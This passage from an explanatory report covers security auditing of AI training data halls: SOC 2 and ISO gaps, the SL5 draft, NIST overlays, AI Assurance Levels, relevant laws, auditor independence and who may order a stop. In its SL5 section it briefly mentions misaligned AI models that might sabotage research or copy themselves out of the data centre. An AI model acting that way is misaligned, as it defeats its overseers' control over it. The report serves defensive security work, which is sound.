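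ISO certifiers may also visit only a sample of buildings. For an organisation with many similar sites, a common rule is to visit about the square root of the number of sites in the first audit, so certifiers might visit five of an operator's 25 data centres.

### Relying on the landlord's report

In a rented building, the landlord usually controls the doors, power and cooling. Under the carve-out method, a tenant can exclude these from its own SOC 2 report and rely on the landlord's. The tenant's auditor then checks that the tenant obtains and reads the landlord's report, but doesn't test the landlord's controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests both companies' controls, which requires the landlord's cooperation.

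Suppose the example hall is in a rented building and both companies have SOC 2 reports.

| Item | Tenant's report | Landlord's report |
|---|---|---|
| Front door and guards | Relies on the landlord | Tested |
| Servers and management controllers | Tested | Left to the tenant |
| Cooling units | Relies on the landlord | Tested for reliability |
| Link from switch M7 to a cooling switch | Not covered | Not covered |
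| Cooling contractor's modem | Not covered | Not covered |

Both reports can be accurate, and everything the auditors tested can be free of faults, while the link and the modem stay in place. To find such gaps, the auditor can go through the list of everything on the cluster's boundary and record who tested each item and how. The auditor then needs to visit any item that has no tester recorded.

The two reports may also cover different periods. If the landlord's report ends in September and the tenant's in December, the landlord typically covers the remaining three months with a "bridge letter", in which its management states that nothing important has changed. A contractor can leave a lot of equipment behind in that time, and management's statement is not evidence that none was left.

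### Gaps in the general standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines how well SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several other standards fit data centres that train the most advanced models. It concludes that the common standards work well in the settings they were written for, and that many of their controls are still essential, but that they were not designed for AI training.

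Ordinary data-centre security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building, which a firewall can inspect. In a training cluster, however, far more data moves between accelerators inside the building than anywhere else, over a fabric with no inspection points. An operator could therefore pass a test of its outer firewall without being able to see what happens in most of its network.

Existing standards also don't adequately cover the systems that store checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training run saves so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. An auditor who inspects only the official store of model weights could miss several complete copies on other storage units. The foundation recommends treating every checkpoint store as a highly privileged system.

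It recommends similar treatment for the management network. It also found that current standards rarely call for enough protection against radio and electrical emissions, except in classified settings, and that buyers have little power to demand better security because so few companies supply AI hardware.

The analysis covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant. A shared building has all these gaps, plus the gap between the landlord's report and the tenant's. Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation suggests starting with the strictest control set in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and adapting it to AI clusters. Such an adaptation is called an overlay.

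### The SL5 draft

The most demanding overlay so far is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues for Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state backing. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, appears to be the only version.

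The draft prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks. The network may still span several buildings, including a remote office, if encrypted links join them and every building meets the same requirements. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that one manufacturer's mistake doesn't expose the traffic. An auditor who is told that an SL5 cluster is air-gapped should therefore ask for a list of all its buildings and inspect any remote office as well as the data hall.

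Within the network, the model weights sit in "weight enclaves", each of which must fit in one building. Enclaves may not have direct network connections to each other, and staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the wider SL5 network.

Wireless devices are banned wherever the SL5 network operates, and staff must remove or disable any wireless hardware built into equipment. This makes a radio survey easier to interpret, because any transmission from inside is a violation. Racks in the enclaves also need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion.

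The draft's acceptance tests on sampled accelerators and its X-ray and electrical inspections would add the hardware checks that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 lack. The draft also calls for exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. An auditor should ask what interval the organisation chose and why.

The draft is deliberately incomplete. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features, and relies on existing government standards for much of the rest. It leaves measures specific to misaligned AI (models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data centre) for a later version, although many defences against spies would also hinder such models.

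The draft standard also leaves open who should check compliance. For now, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. Security staff from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contributed to the draft. Their knowledge probably made it more practical, but a standard that companies help write and then certify themselves against needs an outside check at some stage.

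### NIST's overlays

NIST is preparing its own overlays for AI, but they are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline and moved the target for the first two volumes to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The outline was still the latest document on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, when NIST updated the page on 20 October. The title changed because a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an auditor may find the same project under two names.

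The outline isn't much help for a training hall. Its examples are a program that predicts when machines need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Its proposed physical controls cover voltage regulation and environmental alarms, but not hardware inspections for tampering. A later volume for AI developers should be more relevant. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

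NIST's outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate set of controls in place, which is meant for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the high set, and NIST has said it will revisit its assumption. The choice matters to an auditor because an overlay adds to the underlying controls, so if the starting set is too weak for a data hall that holds model weights, the added controls have to make up the difference.

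### Four levels of assurance

A standard lists what a company should do, but readers of an audit report also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a 2026 proposal, would grade audits of leading AI companies on four levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Access to a model through an interface, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
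| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Altered hardware, compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections of buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

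The cost estimates are very uncertain. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

AAL-4 does not make that assumption. Its methods include inspecting buildings at short notice, interviewing staff, destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering, and paying rewards to employees who reveal unaccounted-for computing. It is meant for cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

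The proposal describes AAL-4 as infeasible today and AAL-3 as at least very difficult. The hardest problem is knowing whether the company has left anything out of what it shows the auditor, since the omission may be as small as a USB stick with model weights on it. Monitoring has to be continuous because the systems change quickly, but much of the technology for it, such as verified tools for recording what every chip does, isn't ready. Giving several teams this much access also increases the risk of a leak. According to the proposal, AAL-4 might become possible in late 2027 if large investments begin soon.

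The four levels are better suited to detecting deliberate deception than to finding leftover equipment. The proposal lists inspections of buildings only at AAL-4, although AAL-3 auditors may examine any system they choose. But finding a forgotten modem doesn't require continuous monitoring or assuming the company is lying. The two-person, 13-day walkdown of the example hall would be a small addition to a million-dollar audit. It would make sense to include a basic walkdown at AAL-2 and keep the destructive tests for higher levels.

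The proposal's strongest argument is that an audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the whole company. For example, a company may protect its public service well but store its model weights on poorly guarded machines, or an auditor may examine a test configuration that differs from the one in use. The same problem applies to data halls, so the report on a single hall should name the company's other halls and say that nobody inspected them.

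### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to write, publish or report something. Several use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, to decide which companies they cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

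The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the data centre itself. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show compliance, includes restricting physical access to data centres and regularly inspecting them for unauthorised people or devices. An access audit needs this kind of search, but the company can carry it out with its own staff. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, for instance through an interface or its source code, but these powers don't include routine inspections of the building.

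California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. A developer could comply with either law without an outsider visiting a data hall. It could face a penalty for describing its security falsely, but a false description is hard to detect from the document alone.

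In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept its auditor out of a data hall would violate the accord without breaking the law. Appointing an auditor also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will inspect the building rather than only read documents about it.

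US export rules provide the clearest example of a site visit. In October 2024, the Commerce Department created a programme that lets data centres abroad apply for standing approval to receive advanced chips, instead of a licence for each shipment. Applicants must describe their physical and network security and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. For chips sold outside such a programme, the controls depend on knowing where the chips end up and who uses them, but Ansari notes that the controls themselves include no way to verify this after the sale.

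| Rule | Binding? | Does an outsider have to enter the hall? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not routinely |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | No, though someone has to inspect it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on what the auditor does |
| US data-centre export programme | For companies that want the approval | Yes, if officials ask for a review |

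Even an export review may not find a residual access path. Officials mainly check whether the chips are still there and whether a prohibited customer is using them, so they could count all 10,000 accelerators correctly and still miss the cooling contractor's modem.

Governments can check some claims without visiting a data centre. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long for billing, and Ansari considers these records usable for monitoring now. In cooperative tests, software could distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. These methods could expose an undeclared training run, but they don't reveal undocumented cables.

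A reporting threshold based on computing power can exempt an entire data hall. A 2023 US executive order set the threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If each of the example hall's 10,000 accelerators performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hall reaches only a tenth of that threshold, yet it could hold a complete copy of a leading model's weights.

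### The case against letting auditors in

An operator can object that an outside audit creates the risks it is supposed to reduce. The auditors gain access to rooms that few employees may enter. They bring laptops, cameras and test equipment, any of which could carry data out or be left behind. They also write a list of the hall's weaknesses, which would be very useful to an attacker. A firm that audits several AI companies would hold several such lists, and the theft of METR's access key shows that attackers target organisations of this kind.

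An audit adds few visits to a data centre. If two technicians attend each of 30 server repairs a month, they make 720 visits a year, while two auditors on a 13-day walkdown make 26. But an auditor sees the drawings, the settings and every rack, whereas a technician typically sees one server, so the auditor needs tighter controls than an ordinary contractor.

Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a continuous escort in protected areas, and staff log everything the visitor does. Two cleared people have to be present at all times, so a 13-day walkdown would take 26 person-days of their time. An escort can also hinder the audit, for instance by hurrying the auditor past a cabinet. The contract should let the auditor choose where to go, and the report should record any refusal and the escort's reason.

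Using instruments that the operator supplies and keeps also reduces the risk, provided the auditor can test them. Before a radio survey, for example, the auditor can take the operator's receiver outside the protected area and check that it detects a transmitter of known strength. If the receiver misses it, finding no signals in the hall is not evidence that the hall has no transmitters.

Vetting reduces the chance that an auditor is working for someone else. The SL5 draft has five levels of screening for staff, with disclosure forms modelled on those for US government clearances. Staff at the most sensitive level repeat the screening every 13 months, and those at the least sensitive every 18. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and may need official help to reach this level of security. The same limit applies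 to audit firms, so vetting works best as a supplement to escorts.

The list of weaknesses is the hardest part of an audit to protect, because the audit is useless if nobody can read it. Under the AAL proposal, the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other staff and agencies would receive a lightly redacted version, and the public would receive a short summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusion. For a data hall, the summary could include the fact that auditors found three undocumented connections and confirmed the removal of all three, without giving their locations.

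An operator should fix a dangerous fault before the report circulates, but the report should still include it. Otherwise a company could correct each finding and end every year with a clean report, and nobody outside would learn that its contractors keep leaving modems behind. The detailed working papers can stay in a locked room at the site, as long as another auditor can check them there.

With these controls in place, most of the objection no longer applies to an ordinary audit, because the remaining risk is similar to one the operator already accepts from its maintenance contractors. The objection is stronger for AAL-4, which involves several independent teams and unannounced visits. If an operator refuses access to something important without a good reason, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, as financial auditors can.

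### Who employs and pays the auditor

An operator could avoid giving outsiders access by relying on internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers an in-house team, an outside provider, and a mixture in which an internal chief auditor brings in specialists. It also considers schedules from yearly reviews to continuous auditing, and sources such as policies, interviews, logs and infrastructure. In a data hall, an in-house team has the advantage of being able to look inside a pump cabinet on any day and knowing which contractors were there last month.

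Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers. If they report to a manager who wants to open the data hall on schedule, they have a reason to overlook a missing cable record. Reporting to the board instead reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. It is sensible for internal auditors to do the frequent checks and for outside auditors to repeat a random sample of them, including some that found no problems.

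Outside auditors have a similar problem, because the company they inspect usually chooses and pays them. A fee that doesn't depend on the result is a minimum safeguard, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Rules for financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A specialist firm may find it hard to stay below that share because there are so few leading AI companies. Its experts may also own shares in AI companies they used to work for.

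From AAL-3 upwards, the AAL proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. For example, the industry could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to assign auditors. That body would also need to inspect the auditors' work, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done for the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

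Auditors of a data hall also have to be independent of its builders and suppliers. A firm that laid the cables shouldn't certify the port map, and one that sells monitoring equipment has a commercial reason to find monitoring inadequate. Small audit firms may also fear a lawsuit if an honest finding lowers a company's share price. Legal protection for careful, good-faith work could help, but it shouldn't cover an auditor who signs off on servers nobody inspected.

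### Who may order a stop

An auditor who finds an open route to the model weights usually has no power to close it. A SOC 2 auditor can give an adverse opinion, and an ISO 27001 certifier can suspend the certificate, but the servers keep running. Under the AAL proposal, a certificate would be suspended automatically after an important change until a review. This would warn customers sooner but wouldn't disconnect anything.

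Government powers are also indirect. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is different from ordering a data centre to unplug a cable. California can seek fines. The Commerce Department can withdraw its approval for future chip shipments, but chips already installed would still work. In most cases, therefore, the operator decides whether to stop operations, or the landlord does if the lease allows it to cut the power.

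A one-day stop in the example hall could cost as much as a whole AAL-1 audit. If each of the hall's 10,000 accelerators rents for $2 an hour, together they earn $480,000 a day. The manager responsible for that income has a strong reason to avoid a stop by calling a finding minor, and an auditor who depends on the same manager for next year's contract has a reason to agree.

An operator can use the audit contract to separate safety from schedule, as the Navy does, but on a smaller scale. The auditor would report an open route immediately to a named security director who isn't responsible for the hall's income. The director would have one hour to have the affected part isolated or explain in writing to the board why it should stay connected. An authorised technician would do the disconnecting, because giving an outside auditor the ability to turn off the hall would create another access path.

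Most findings could be fixed without stopping the whole hall. For example, the technician could disconnect switch M7 from the cooling controls by unplugging one cable while training continued, provided someone had first checked that the cooling alarms didn't depend on that connection.
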